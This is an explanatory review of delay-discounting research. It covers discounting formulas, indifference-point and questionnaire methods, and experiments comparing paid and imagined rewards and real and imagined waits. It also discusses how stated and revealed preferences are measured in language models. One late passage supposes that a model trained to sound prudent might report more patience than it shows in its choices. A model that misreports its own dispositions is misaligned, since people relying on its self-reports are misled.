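# Hypothetical and Real Choices Between Sooner and Later Rewards, in People and in Language Models

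## How choices between sooner and later rewards are measured

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Someone who saves for retirement, stays in school or gives up an evening's football to finish a piece of work accepts less now in exchange for more later. Economists study these choices under the name "time preference", and psychologists use the name "delay discounting". Both fields start from the observation that most people, and animals too, would rather have the same reward sooner than later (Cheung, 2024, *Time Preference*).

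Researchers usually measure impatience by asking people to choose between a sooner reward and a later one. In many studies, nobody receives either reward, so experimenters have had to test whether the answers match what people would do with real money and a real wait. The same doubt applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots, because a model can answer a question about waiting six months without waiting or receiving anything.

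### Finding the indifference point

The standard test offers a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, such as $70 today or $100 in three months. A single choice gives little information, because a person who takes the $70 might also have taken $40, or might have waited for the $100 if the sooner offer had been $65. The useful quantity is the indifference point, the sooner amount that the person values exactly as much as the delayed reward.

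An adjusting-amount procedure, also known as titration or a staircase, finds the indifference point in a few questions. In *Assessing the relationship between delay discounting and decisions*, a study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, participants first chose between $1,000 now and $2,000 in three years. Those who preferred to wait were then offered $1,500 now against the same $2,000, and those who took the $1,500 were next offered $1,250. Each change was half the size of the one before, so the sixth answer narrowed the indifference point to a range of about $31. Participants answered the six questions at each of seven delays, from one week to ten years.

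An older version takes longer. Madden, Begotka and colleagues (2003), in *Delay Discounting of Real and Hypothetical Rewards*, had 20 students choose between $10 after a delay and an immediate amount printed on a card. The students worked through 27 cards, from $10 down to one cent and then back up, and the researchers averaged the two amounts at which each student switched. Each student did this for eight delays, from six hours to a year, making more than 400 choices per condition.

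Economists often prefer a fixed list of choices to a staircase because, as Cheung explains, they worry that a participant who expects payment could misreport their preferences early on to get better offers later.

### Two discounting formulas

An indifference point shows how far one delay lowers the value of one reward. To summarise several of them in a single number, researchers fit a curve through them, and two curves dominate. The exponential formula comes from economics:

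V = A · e^(−kD)

The hyperbolic formula comes from psychology, where Mazur proposed it in 1987 on the basis of experiments with animals:

V = A / (1 + kD)

In both equations, A is the amount of the delayed reward, D is the delay and V is what the reward is worth to the chooser now. The researcher estimates the discount rate, k, from the choices, and a higher k means less patience.

For a person with a hyperbolic k of 0.013 per day, $100 in 60 days is worth 100/(1 + 0.013 × 60), or about $56 today. The exponential formula with the same k gives about $46. A k from one formula therefore can't be compared directly with a k from the other. Madden and colleagues fitted both curves to the same set of answers about imagined money and obtained a k of 0.0042 with the hyperbolic curve and 0.0025 with the exponential one.

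Economists and computer scientists often write exponential discounting with a discount factor δ in place of k. The factor is the share of its value that a reward keeps for each further period of delay, so V = A · δ^D, and a δ of 1 means no discounting. An exponential k of 0.013 per day corresponds to a δ of about 0.987 per day, or less than 0.01 per year, so readers need to know the length of the period to interpret a discount factor.

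Exponential discounting reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for every extra day of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, that percentage shrinks as the delay grows. With k = 0.013, the first day takes off 1.3 percent of the remaining value, and the 366th takes off about 0.2 percent. In the hyperbolic model, 1/k is the delay at which a reward has lost half its value, here 77 days. *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population* used this as a shortcut for estimating k. Its researchers fixed the amounts at 50,000 yen now and 100,000 yen later, adjusted the delay over five questions to find the half-value point, and took the reciprocal of that delay as k.

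People's answers fit the hyperbola better than the exponential curve. Madden and colleagues knew of no comparison that had favoured the exponential curve. In their data, the hyperbola accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the median indifference points for real money, and the exponential curve accounted for 73 percent. Both formulas have one free parameter, so the hyperbola's better fit was not due to greater flexibility. Green and Myerson (2004), in *A Discounting Framework for Choice With Delayed and Probabilistic Rewards*, reviewed the wider literature and found that a hyperbola-like function describes the discounting of both delayed and uncertain rewards.

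Still, k summarises choices, which depend on more than a person's attitude to delay. Cheung gives the example of a person who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. She may dislike waiting, or she may have little use for a second apple. A researcher using a formula that treats two apples as twice as good as one would attribute her choice entirely to impatience. Economists have tried to correct for this but disagree about the size of the correction. Discount rates fall a good deal when economists estimate the value of extra money from choices between gambles, but hardly change when they estimate it from choices over time.

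### Preference reversal and present bias

With a hyperbolic curve, delaying both rewards by the same amount can reverse a person's choice, which an exponential curve rules out. The person with k = 0.013, choosing between $60 today and $100 in 60 days, takes the $60 because the $100 is worth $56 to her now. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, the choice is between $60 in 30 days and $100 in 90 days. The smaller reward is then worth 60/1.39, about $43, and the larger is worth 100/2.17, about $46, so she chooses the $100.

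If she keeps to the formula, she will also change her plan once the $60 is less than about 13 days away, because she will then value it more than the $100. This is called a preference reversal. An exponential chooser never makes one, because adding 30 days to both delays multiplies both values by the same number and so doesn't change which is larger.

Economists usually model the pattern with a quasi-hyperbolic formula instead, which discounts every future period at a constant rate and applies one additional discount to every reward that is not immediate. They call the resulting extra impatience for immediate rewards "present bias". A hyperbolic chooser may switch to the smaller reward some days before it is due, whereas a quasi-hyperbolic chooser switches only when it is available immediately. Many writers use "present bias" for both patterns.

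Cheung points out that a high but constant discount rate makes a person short-sighted in general but does not predict that she will succumb to temptation or break her own plans. For that, her preferences must change as time passes. Most experiments do not observe this change. Researchers ask about the near pair and the far pair in one session and assume that, when the far pair's date arrives, participants will choose from it as they now choose from the near pair. In a longitudinal experiment, researchers ask on the first day and again on the later date, which is a more direct test, but some participants fail to come back.

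### Area under the curve

Both formulas can fit a person's choices badly, which makes k a poor measure. Myerson, Green and Warusawitharana (2001), in *Area under the curve as a measure of discounting*, proposed a measure that needs no formula. The researcher plots the indifference points against delay, joins them with straight lines and calculates the area underneath. Each amount is divided by the delayed reward and each delay by the longest delay, so the area lies between 0 and 1.

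Suppose that for $100 a person's indifference points are $60 at 90 days, $40 at 180 days and $20 at 360 days. The plot starts at a value of 1 for no delay and passes through 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Under each segment is a trapezoid, whose area is its width times the average of its two heights. The three areas are 0.25 × 0.8, 0.25 × 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.3, which add up to 0.475. A larger total area means more patience, so the area falls as k rises.

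Calculating the area under the curve doesn't require choosing a discounting formula, but it does require other decisions. Friedel, Treem and colleagues (2025), in *Clarifications for calculating area under the curve for discounting data*, point out that researchers often fail to report whether they added a starting value at zero delay, which matters a great deal in newer versions of the measure that rescale the delays. The area is also relative to the longest delay, so an area of 0.5 over 30 seconds describes a very different degree of patience from the same area over ten years.

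### The Kirby questionnaire

The most convenient method uses a fixed set of questions instead of titration. In *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), Kirby, Petry and Bickel gave 56 heroin addicts and 60 controls 27 choices between a smaller sum immediately ($11 to $80) and a larger sum after a week to six months ($25 to $85). The addicts' discount rates were on average twice those of the controls. The questions have since become a standard test named after Kirby.

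Every question has a value of k at which its two options are worth the same. CamCOPS's *Kirby Monetary Choice Questionnaire (MCQ)*, the manual page of a software package for psychological testing, derives it by setting the immediate amount A₁ equal to the hyperbolic value of the delayed amount A₂:

k = (A₂ − A₁) / (A₁ · D)

For $54 today or $55 in 117 days, this value is 0.00016, and only a very patient person would wait. For $11 today or $30 in 7 days, it is 0.25, and all but very impatient people would wait. A person's k is below the question's value if they wait and above it if they take the money now. PhenX's *Monetary-Choice Questionnaire*, a worksheet from a library of standard research protocols, lists the values for all 27 questions. Only nine of the values are different. Three questions share each one, with a small, medium and large reward, because people tend to discount small rewards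 more steeply than large ones.

The score is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the two neighbouring values between which the person switches. The chooser with k = 0.013 takes the immediate money in the questions at 0.006 and waits in those at 0.016, so her score is 0.0098. Anyone else whose true rate lies between 0.006 and 0.016 gets the same score, and the next score up is about 0.026. A consistent respondent can therefore get one of only ten scores: eight midpoints and the two extremes. Researchers who score the three reward sizes separately and average the results have a somewhat longer but still fixed list of possible scores.

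The questionnaire can only set a bound on k at the extremes. A person who takes the immediate money every time scores 0.25, whether a reward loses half its value for her in four days or in four hours. For this reason, an extended version used in *Temporal distortion may mediate the association between problematic mobile gaming and delay* adds nine questions with values of k up to 4.0. People also answer inconsistently. The usual scoring rule assigns the k that agrees with the most choices, so even someone who answered at random gets a score, and some researchers exclude anyone whose consistency falls below 80 percent. *Discounting of Delayed Rewards* (Myerson, Baumann and Green, 2014) tried several scores, including a simpler one, the proportion of choices for the delayed reward, which assumes no discounting formula.

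### Is the reward delivered, and is the delay sat through?

In a discounting task, the reward and the delay can each be real or hypothetical. The chooser may or may not receive the reward, and may or may not have to wait through the delay before the task continues. People often speak of "real" and "hypothetical" tasks as though there were only two kinds.

| | Reward only imagined | Reward delivered, or potentially real |
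|---|---|---|
| **Delay described** | Kirby questionnaire with imagined money | Laboratory choice in which one answer, picked at random, is paid on its date |
| **Delay sat through** | Waiting task for points that buy nothing | Animal-style waiting task: choose, wait, eat, choose again |

The Madden experiment is an example of the top right cell. Before the paid condition, the experimenter told students that their preferences would go into a hat and that they would draw one. A student who drew an immediate reward got a cheque on the spot, and a student who drew a delayed one got a $10 cheque after the delay. Any choice could be the one that counted, so each was potentially real. A student who chose a reward six months away could still answer the next question right away, and anyone who had to wait for payment spent the delay living an ordinary life outside the laboratory.

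In the bottom row, the subject has to wait through the delay. A pigeon that picks the larger portion of food gets neither the food nor another choice until the delay ends. Versions for people therefore have to use short delays, such as the 5 to 60 seconds in the studies behind *Temporal reward discounting in children, adolescents, and emerging adults*.

The same questionnaire can belong in different cells depending on how researchers use it. Kirby, Petry and Bickel gave each participant a one-in-six chance of receiving the reward they chose on one random trial, which puts the original questionnaire in the top right. Other researchers have used the same 27 questions but told respondents to imagine the money, which moves it to the top left. Paying participants seems to matter little, since experiments with paid and imagined money have mostly found similar discount rates. But those experiments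 compare only the two cells in the top row, so they don't show how sitting through the delay would affect choices. Comparing a questionnaire with a pigeon's waiting task can't isolate that effect either, because the reward, the species and the time scale change along with the delay.

Participants who doubt that a delayed cheque will arrive, or who expect trouble collecting it, have a reason unrelated to patience to take the money now. Cheung warns that such doubts make people look more impatient than they are, and more present-biased if only the immediate payment seems safe.

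### Stated and revealed preference

Economists have long distinguished the preferences people state from those they reveal through their behaviour. When studying patience, researchers infer a stated time preference from answers to questions about described options, and a revealed time preference from choices whose delays and rewards then occur.

Research on language models often uses "revealed preference" much more loosely. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, adopt the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences but apply "revealed" to the decisions that models make in concrete written scenarios. In one case, they asked a model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told it that it controlled the trolley. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, likewise count abstract comparisons between values as stated preferences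 and choices in 3,000 written dilemmas as revealed ones. Both studies compare a model's written answers to general questions with its written answers to detailed ones, and none of the answers has consequences.

The answer format can also affect such comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues tested 24 models under three answer formats, and the models' choices had no consequences in any of them. When the models had to pick an option in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the rank correlation between stated and "revealed" values for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When those answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models dropped to around zero or below.

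Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object to the trolley design on these grounds and set a stricter standard, under which a choice counts as revealed only if the model must then carry it out. Their models chose, for example, between a shorter and a longer list to alphabetise, and then had to alphabetise it. In one experiment, however, the researchers stopped the work after 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to save money, though the models did not know this when they chose. By this standard, a choice in a story where a model "waits" ten days for a larger payment is hypothetical, like an answer to a questionnaire, however vivid the story is.

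## Imagined and paid money in human experiments

The simplest way to test whether payment matters is to ask people the same questions about imagined money and money they may really receive. If the delays are described in both cases, any difference in the answers should come from whether the money is real. Most such experiments have found no difference, although many were too small to rule one out.

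### Early signs of a difference

In a 1997 review, Kirby compared discount rates from published studies and found that people discounted real rewards more steeply than hypothetical ones. But the studies used different procedures and offered different sums. Researchers who don't have to pay can ask about $1,000, while those who do usually offer much less, and people discount small rewards more steeply than large ones. Madden and colleagues cite later evidence that the gap in Kirby's review came from the size of the rewards.

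The economists Coller and Williams (1999), who designed the fixed list of choices that many economic experiments now use, also found a weakly significant difference between paid and hypothetical choices. But they assigned whole sessions to one condition or the other, as Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2020) point out in *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same*. People in different sessions may differ for many reasons, such as who was free at that hour, and with few sessions these differences can easily look like an effect of payment.

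### Asking the same people twice

Johnson and Bickel (2002), in *Within-subject comparison of real and hypothetical money rewards in delay discounting*, avoided both problems by offering the same people real and imagined rewards over the same range, from $10 to $250. Paying each participant several of the rewards was expensive, so they tested only six people. Five showed no systematic difference between real and imagined money. The sixth discounted imagined money more steeply, the reverse of the pattern in Kirby's review.

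To afford a larger sample, Madden and colleagues cut the delayed reward to $10 and paid each of their 20 students only once. Half the students answered for real money first and half for imagined money first. Between the two rounds, the students did single-digit sums for 20 minutes, which the researchers hoped would make it harder to remember and repeat their earlier answers.

The two conditions gave almost the same result. The hyperbolic curve through the median answers had a k of 0.0044 for real money and 0.0042 for imagined money, so the $10 lost half its value after about 227 and 238 days, respectively. Individual students were also consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between their discount rates in the two conditions, measured on a logarithmic scale.

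Students could have earned more under this payment rule by exaggerating how much the delayed $10 was worth to them, which would have made them appear more patient. A student who drew a delayed payment got $10 whatever their answers had been, but one who drew an immediate payment got their own indifference point for that delay. There is little sign that many students exaggerated, since they were, if anything, slightly less patient with real money.

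A more serious worry was that the students had repeated their earlier answers. The instructions for the imagined rewards asked them to choose as though they would receive the money, and a cooperative student could do that by giving the same answers again. To check for this, Madden and colleagues compared the ten students who began with real money to the ten who began with imagined money. The difference was not significant (p = 0.29), but they acknowledged that groups of ten might be too small to detect one.

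Madden, Raiff and colleagues (2004), in *Delay Discounting of Potentially Real and Hypothetical Rewards II*, followed this up by offering real and hypothetical rewards to different people, so that no one could repeat their earlier answers. They found no significant effect of payment. In a second experiment, they made a larger share of the rewards real and compared the conditions both between different people and within the same people, and again found no significant effect.

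### When every choice is paid

In all of these experiments, most of the "real" choices went unpaid. Madden and colleagues counted 216 choices in the real-money condition of their 2003 study, one for each combination of amount and delay, and delivered the reward for only one. Each choice had a one-in-216 chance of being drawn, so a careless answer that would cost a participant a dollar if drawn cost less than half a cent on average. Participants may have given the same answers in the real-money and hypothetical conditions because neither gave them much reason to take any single question seriously.

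Lagorio and Madden (2005), in *Delay Discounting of Real and Hypothetical Rewards III*, tested this possibility by making the experiment more like one with animals. Six college students came in for daily sessions, and in the real-reward condition they experienced the consequence of every choice. The sessions included forced-choice trials, which offered only one option so that students experienced outcomes they might otherwise never choose. The researchers also kept measuring until each student's choices were stable, in case students needed more than one session to work out what they wanted.

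The students' choices did not differ systematically between real and hypothetical rewards, and their answers about hypothetical rewards did not change systematically from the first day to the later sessions. This is the best evidence that moving from potentially real to fully real rewards makes little difference, but it comes from six students. Repeated sessions give a good picture of each person but can't show how common an exception would be in a larger population.

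Other groups have reported similar results with different participants and methods. Brañas-Garza and colleagues list two such experiments. Bickel and colleagues (2009) used brain imaging and found no significant difference in behaviour or brain activity between imagined and paid money. Lawyer and colleagues (2011) tested people who were not students, some of them dependent on nicotine. Their experiment is useful because researchers often use imagined money to study addiction, and Madden and colleagues had excluded smokers, binge drinkers and users of illegal drugs from their 2003 study.

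### What a null result can show

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero. If they would not be surprising, there may be no difference, or the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect one. Johnson and Bickel's result is imprecise because the sample was small. If one person in a sample of six responds differently to real money, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share in the population runs from under 1 percent to about 64 percent.

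An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that two conditions are equivalent. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against each bound. If both are significant at the 5 percent level, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the bounds, and the researcher can call the conditions equivalent by that standard.

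Suppose an experimenter decides that a difference in patience of less than 0.3 standard deviations is too small to matter. (The standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.) She assigns 20 people to real money and another 20 to imagined money, and the groups turn out to differ by 0.1 standard deviations. With n people in each group, the 90 percent interval is approximately:

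observed difference ± 1.645 × √(2/n)

With 20 people per group, the interval runs from about −0.42 to +0.62. It includes zero, so she has found no significant difference, but it also includes differences twice as large as her bound. Even if the two groups had matched exactly, the interval would have run from −0.52 to +0.52, so this experiment could not have shown equivalence whatever the answers were. With 240 people per group and the same observed difference, the interval runs from −0.05 to +0.25, which is within her bound, so the test shows equivalence.

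Experiments that test the same people twice can reach the same precision with far fewer participants. If people's answers in the two conditions correlate at 0.92, as in Madden and colleagues' 2003 data, differences between people largely cancel out, and 20 participants give an interval of roughly 0.15 either way. That is about as precise as the comparison with 240 people per group. But if the students remembered their earlier answers and repeated them, the high correlation partly reflects memory, and the narrow interval is weak evidence about the effect of payment.

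Matusiewicz and colleagues (2013) introduced equivalence testing to this literature. They measured discounting twice, one week apart, and found no significant difference between paid and hypothetical choices either time. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* (Rasmussen, Camp and Lawyer, 2024) cites the experiment to support its conclusion that real and imagined money give similar, and in some cases statistically equivalent, results. However, the experiment was a small laboratory study. Brañas-Garza and colleagues report that samples in this line of research range from 6 to 60 people.

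### The larger comparison in Spain, Nigeria and Britain

Brañas-Garza and colleagues compared real and imagined rewards with more people than earlier studies, and outside the university. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions. In the first, everybody received the reward for one randomly chosen decision. In the second, only one participant in ten did, which is a common way to save money. In the third, nobody did. Participants knew their own payment rule but not that there were others.

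Each person made 20 choices. In ten, the sooner payment was available today and the later one in a month. In the other ten, the payments were due in one month and seven months. For students in Seville, the sooner amount was always €10 and the later amount rose from €10 to €16. In Nigeria, the sooner amount was 400 naira and the later amount was up to 640 naira, and the researchers paid participants by adding credit to their phones.

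The researchers used the two sets of choices to estimate both parts of the quasi-hyperbolic formula, the constant monthly discount factor δ and the one-time discount β for rewards that aren't immediate. A β of 0.84 means that a reward loses 16 percent of its value just because it isn't available today. The researchers also counted how often each person chose the later payment, which requires no formula.

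| | Seville: average when paid | Seville: imagined minus paid | Nigeria: average when paid | Nigeria: imagined minus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.84 | −0.003 | 0.74 | −0.003 |
| δ, per month | 0.94 | 0.000 | 0.93 | +0.003 |
| Later payments chosen out of 10, today or one month | 5.6 | 0.00 | 2.5 | +0.06 |
| Later payments chosen out of 10, one or seven months | 2.7 | +0.10 | 1.4 | +0.37 |

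None of these differences was significant. The researchers had expected the largest effect on β, because only real payments give people reason to doubt that later money will arrive, and that doubt can make them look present-biased. But the estimates of β were almost identical.

The researchers set the bound for the equivalence tests at 0.3 standard deviations, a conventional benchmark for a small effect, because they found no comparable experiment from which to judge what size of difference matters. In Nigeria, with about 240 people per condition, all four measures passed. In Seville, with 40 students per condition, three of the four were neither significantly different nor shown to be equivalent. The researchers counted the fourth, β, as equivalent, but the standard error they report implies a 90 percent interval from about −0.36 to +0.38 standard deviations, which extends beyond the bound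 in both directions.

The Nigerian result is limited because most participants took the sooner money all ten times. 65 percent did so when the choice was between today and next month, and 80 percent when it was between one month and seven months. Someone who turns down 640 naira next month for 400 today might also have turned down 800, or 2,000, but the list doesn't measure this difference. If most participants in both the imagined and paid conditions are at the end of the scale, the averages will look similar even if payment affects how impatient they are.

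Payment might also make people answer more carefully without changing the average answer. There was no sign of this in Seville, but in Nigeria the standard deviation of choices between rewards in one month and in seven months was about 21 percent higher when the money was imagined. The researchers calculated that a study using imagined money would need almost 50 percent more participants to estimate long-term patience equally precisely, though that may still be far cheaper than paying everyone.

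The 2020 version of the work reached a different conclusion about paying one person in ten. In Nigeria, people in that condition chose the later payment about 0.5 more times on average in the long-delay questions than people who were certain to be paid (p = 0.04). An online experiment with 637 people found a similar gap between the one-in-ten condition and imagined money. The researchers concluded that imagined money was a good substitute for real payment but a one-in-ten chance of payment was not. This would be odd if only the incentive to answer carefully mattered.

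The version of *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* published in *Experimental Economics* in 2023 did not support that conclusion. It combined the Spanish and Nigerian experiments with online experiments in Britain, for a total of 2,038 participants. On all four measures, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than 0.18 standard deviations between real payment and either imagined money or a one-in-ten chance of payment. The earlier finding was only just significant, and only on some of several measures, so its disappearance is not very surprising.

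Given how much people varied in Seville and Nigeria, 0.18 standard deviations is between half and three-quarters of one choice out of ten. A difference that small is acceptable for many purposes, but it could matter in a study of a small effect. According to Rasmussen and colleagues, attempts to make people more patient, such as having them picture future events in detail, usually have an effect size below 0.2 on discounting. A researcher who paid one group and not the other could mistake a difference caused by payment for an effect of the treatment. If both groups answered about imagined money, a constant bias would cancel out.

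The results also concern averages, which could match even if payment made some people more patient and others less. The high correlation in Madden and colleagues' data counts against this, as does a study of 409 German undergraduates by Falk and colleagues (2015), which Brañas-Garza and colleagues describe. Falk and colleagues found that hypothetical and paid measures of patience were highly correlated and predicted similar behaviour outside the task. They did not test whether one measure gave systematically higher discount rates than the other, so their work complements the equivalence tests.

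Researchers now routinely rely on these findings. For instance, *Delay discounting correlates with depression but does not predict relapse* used imagined rewards on the grounds that most studies had found no systematic difference between real and imagined rewards, though it noted one in which people discounted real rewards slightly less.

### Cigarettes, food and larger sums

Most of the evidence that real and imagined choices agree involves modest amounts of money. Green and Lawyer (2014) found that smokers discounted potentially real cigarettes more steeply than imagined ones, but showed no such difference for money. A smoker who says she would wait for a larger number of imagined cigarettes may therefore be overestimating her patience.

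Findings about money may not hold for food either. Rasmussen and colleagues report that people discount food, alcohol and other drugs more steeply than money, even when researchers match the options for value. In one experiment they describe, people discounted pizza and alcohol more steeply than amounts of money worth the same. These comparisons don't test the effect of payment, but they show that people's discount rate for money is a poor guide to how they will discount something they can consume on the spot. We therefore can't assume that the agreement between imagined and paid money extends to imagined and real food. *Experience Matters* (Steele, Gwinner and colleagues, 2019) studied real and imagined sweets, but with waits of a few seconds that participants could also experience.

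Choices about imagined and paid money are harder to compare when the sums are large and the delays are long. Johnson and Bickel used rewards of up to $250, Madden and colleagues used delays of up to a year, and the Spanish and Nigerian participants waited at most seven months. The procedure addiction researchers use most often was designed with delays of up to 50 years and typically offers a delayed reward of $1,000. An experimenter would have trouble persuading participants that they would be paid in 50 years. Imagined money is most convenient for these large sums and long delays, but nobody has confirmed that people would choose the same way if the money were real.

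The agreement doesn't extend to every kind of decision about money. Madden and colleagues were cautious partly because many earlier studies had found that people take fewer risks when the consequences are real. Brañas-Garza and colleagues warn against applying their result to measures of risk-taking or generosity, and say that real money clearly matters for generosity.

### Why the answers might agree

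A common explanation is that people can imagine receiving money because they have a lifetime of experience with it. They have been paid, have waited to be paid and have regretted spending too soon. Rasmussen and colleagues make the related point that money works so well in experiments because people's experience of exchanging it for goods makes it rewarding. Someone considering $100 in three months can remember what $100 buys and what three months feels like.

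If this is right, the agreement should weaken as the reward or the delay becomes less familiar. A chooser that had never owned or waited for anything would have no such memories. It might still give sensible answers based on what it had learned about other people, as a language model could from text, but those answers would describe other people's patience. They might match the chooser's own behaviour by coincidence, or because it had learned to behave like those people too. Its answers should match its behaviour better after many rounds of choosing and waiting, but the explanation doesn't predict whether it would be more or less patient than it had claimed.

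The simplest form of this explanation does not easily account for the cigarette result, since smokers know cigarettes extremely well and yet their imagined choices differed from their potentially real ones. People may find it easier to remember facts about a reward, such as its price or how long a packet lasts, than to summon a craving. Imagined choices about money would then be easier to make accurately, because choosing between sums depends less on how one feels at that moment. Experience with a reward would also be necessary for accurate answers, but not sufficient.

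Another explanation is that people have no motive to misreport their patience. Somebody who says she would take $54 today over $55 in four months has little reason to lie, and the experimenter has told her that there is no right answer. People do have a motive to exaggerate their generosity when the money is imagined, because they can look kind without giving any money away. If this explanation is right, imagined and real choices about delayed rewards should differ whenever people want to look patient, for instance in a job interview.

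When a chooser has no experience, the absence of a motive to lie is much weaker evidence that its answers are accurate. It could answer honestly and still be wrong, because it has no way of knowing how it would act. It might also have a motive that the people in these experiments lacked. If it had been rewarded for answers that sounded prudent, it could have learned to give patient answers whether or not it went on to make patient choices. Its answers would then predictably overstate its patience.

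Another explanation, which Madden and colleagues raised, is that people treat a small chance of payment as no chance at all. Both conditions would then be questionnaires, so it would be unsurprising if they gave the same results. A chooser with no experience of money should show the same agreement, because it would answer the same questions by the same method both times. Telling a language model that one of its answers will be "paid" might leave its answers unchanged for this reason. Among people, there is better evidence against this explanation, though not much. It comes from Lagorio and Madden's six students, who received what they chose every time, and from the participants in Spain and Nigeria, for whom one choice in 20 was certain to count.

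## Human experiments in which the delay is sat through

In the experiments with real and imagined money, nobody had to sit through a delay before the next choice. Other researchers have made people wait during the experiment, as animals do in discounting experiments, with delays of seconds instead of months. Waiting often changes people's choices, and it seems to matter more than whether the reward is real. But most of these experiments changed several things at once, and short waits also complicate the results because a person can often earn more by refusing to wait.

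### Candy, with and without the wait

Steele and colleagues tested the effects of real rewards and experienced delays separately. Their first experiment compared real candy with imagined candy, and participants waited in both versions. Their second used only imagined candy and varied whether participants waited. Each experiment had 50 participants, who liked chocolate and had agreed not to eat for four hours beforehand. They all completed both versions of the task, in random order.

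Each version had 25 choices, such as one mini M&M in 5 seconds or five in 25 seconds. No delay was longer than 30 seconds. Participants put away their phones and watches, and the screen gave no signal when the delay was over, so they had to judge the time themselves and press a key to collect. A feeder then dropped real M&Ms into a bowl, or the screen added imagined ones to a running total. Thirty seconds later, the next choice appeared. Participants could not save the real M&Ms for after the session.

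For each version, the researchers estimated participants' sensitivity to delay and to amount. Sensitivity to delay measures how much the chance of choosing the larger reward rises as the two delays become more similar. Sensitivity to amount measures how much that chance falls as the two amounts become more similar. A participant who ignored both the delays and the amounts would score zero on each measure.

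Participants made similar choices with real and imagined candy. Their sensitivity to delay (p = 0.11) and to amount (p = 0.65) did not differ significantly between the two versions. Steele and colleagues described the results as nearly identical, but they did not run an equivalence test, and their standard errors are large enough to allow a difference. The 95 percent interval for sensitivity to delay runs from about 5 percent lower with imagined candy to about 45 percent higher.

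An earlier experiment, reported in *The effects of real versus hypothetical reward on delay and probability discounting* (Hinvest and Anderson, 2010), made the same comparison. In it, 38 people chose between rewards of 10 and 20 pence. The delays were always real, but the money was either real or imagined. People were slightly more patient when the money was real, as the researchers had predicted, but the effect depended on which version they did first. A real reward therefore seems to change people's choices only a little, if at all, when they have to wait in both conditions.

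Steele and colleagues' second experiment gave a very different result. In the version without waiting, participants pressed a key to choose, pressed again to collect, and went straight to the next question. The table shows the absolute values of the sensitivities.

| | Delay, real wait | Delay, imagined wait | Amount, real wait | Amount, imagined wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that did the real waits first | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
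| Group that did the imagined waits first | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

People who began with imagined waits responded only weakly to the delays. When the same people then had to wait, their sensitivity to delay more than tripled. People who waited first remained much more sensitive when they moved on to imagined waits, perhaps because they had learned what 25 seconds of waiting feels like.

The exact figures for imagined waits are doubtful. Steele and colleagues report regression coefficients that imply sensitivities to delay of about 1.5 and −0.8, but their summary table gives 3.5 and 1.2. In both sets of figures, people who had not yet waited were the least sensitive. Steele and colleagues also found that a version of k calculated from the two sensitivities hardly changed between conditions, but this holds only for the figures in the summary table.

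Steele and colleagues concluded that people struggle to imagine how a delay will affect them, but careless answering could produce much of the same pattern. Someone who answers partly at random chooses each option closer to half the time, so they will seem more willing to wait in questions where most people refuse, and less willing where most people wait. The group that began with imagined waits showed this pattern. Compared with their choices when they had to wait, they chose the larger reward more often when its delay was five times as long as the smaller reward's, and less often when its delay was only a quarter longer. They were also less sensitive to the number of M&Ms, which people can understand without having to wait.

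The group that waited first provides better evidence that people overstate their patience. They were as sensitive to amounts in the imagined version as in the real one, so they probably weren't answering carelessly. Experience had made their imagined choices more like their real ones, but when the longer delay was five times the shorter one, they still chose the larger reward more often in the imagined version.

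The second experiment has two limitations. The imagined version left out the 30-second pause as well as the delays, so participants could go through it quickly, and the faster pace may have affected their answers. Also, nobody in either experiment received real candy after an imagined delay. A real reward might have made people think harder about delays they didn't have to sit through.

Short waits can also affect choices outside the laboratory. Steele and colleagues cite a trial with three vending machines at a medical centre, in which a 25-second delay on unhealthy snacks significantly increased sales of healthy ones.

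### Seconds that count like days

People usually discount money far less steeply than animals discount food. In *Are people really more patient than other animals?*, Jimura, Myerson and colleagues (2009) gave people real drinks after real delays. People discounted the drinks orders of magnitude more steeply than money, according to a later paper, *Domain independence and stability in young and older adults' discounting* (Jimura, Myerson and colleagues, 2011). This narrows the apparent gap between people and animals, but it doesn't show that waiting caused the steeper discounting, because the reward and the time scale had also changed.

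A later experiment found equally steep discounting with money, so the drinks can't be the whole explanation. Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, tested 63 students in Shanghai. The students chose between four coins immediately and up to ten coins later. In one task the delays were 3 to 64 seconds, and students who chose the later coins had to watch a clock on the screen before collecting them. In another the delays were 3 to 64 days, so the students went straight on to the next question, and the researchers paid them for one choice picked at random.

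At the median discount rates, a reward lost half its value after about 34 seconds in the first task and about 28 days in the second. Lukinova and colleagues found that the discount rate for seconds was more than 10,000 times the rate for days, even after allowing for the larger sums in the second task. If people applied the rate for seconds to longer delays, a reward would lose more than 99.9 percent of its value in a day.

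One possible explanation is that the students looked only at the numbers and so treated "30 seconds" and "30 days" alike. Lukinova and colleagues checked this with another 16 students, who made choices about delays in days and in weeks. A student who ignored the units would discount one week as much as one day. The students did not do this, and their discount rates in the two tasks were close once the researchers converted weeks to days. However, people often convert weeks to days and hardly ever convert days to seconds, so the check doesn't fully rule out that students ignored the units in the main experiment.

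Another explanation is that watching a clock is unpleasant in a way that having money due next month is not. The students may have accepted smaller rewards to avoid boredom as well as delay. Lukinova and colleagues accept that waiting is unpleasant in this way but doubt that this explains the whole gap. If it did, waiting one second would have to reduce a reward's value, by coincidence, about as much as postponing a payment by one day.

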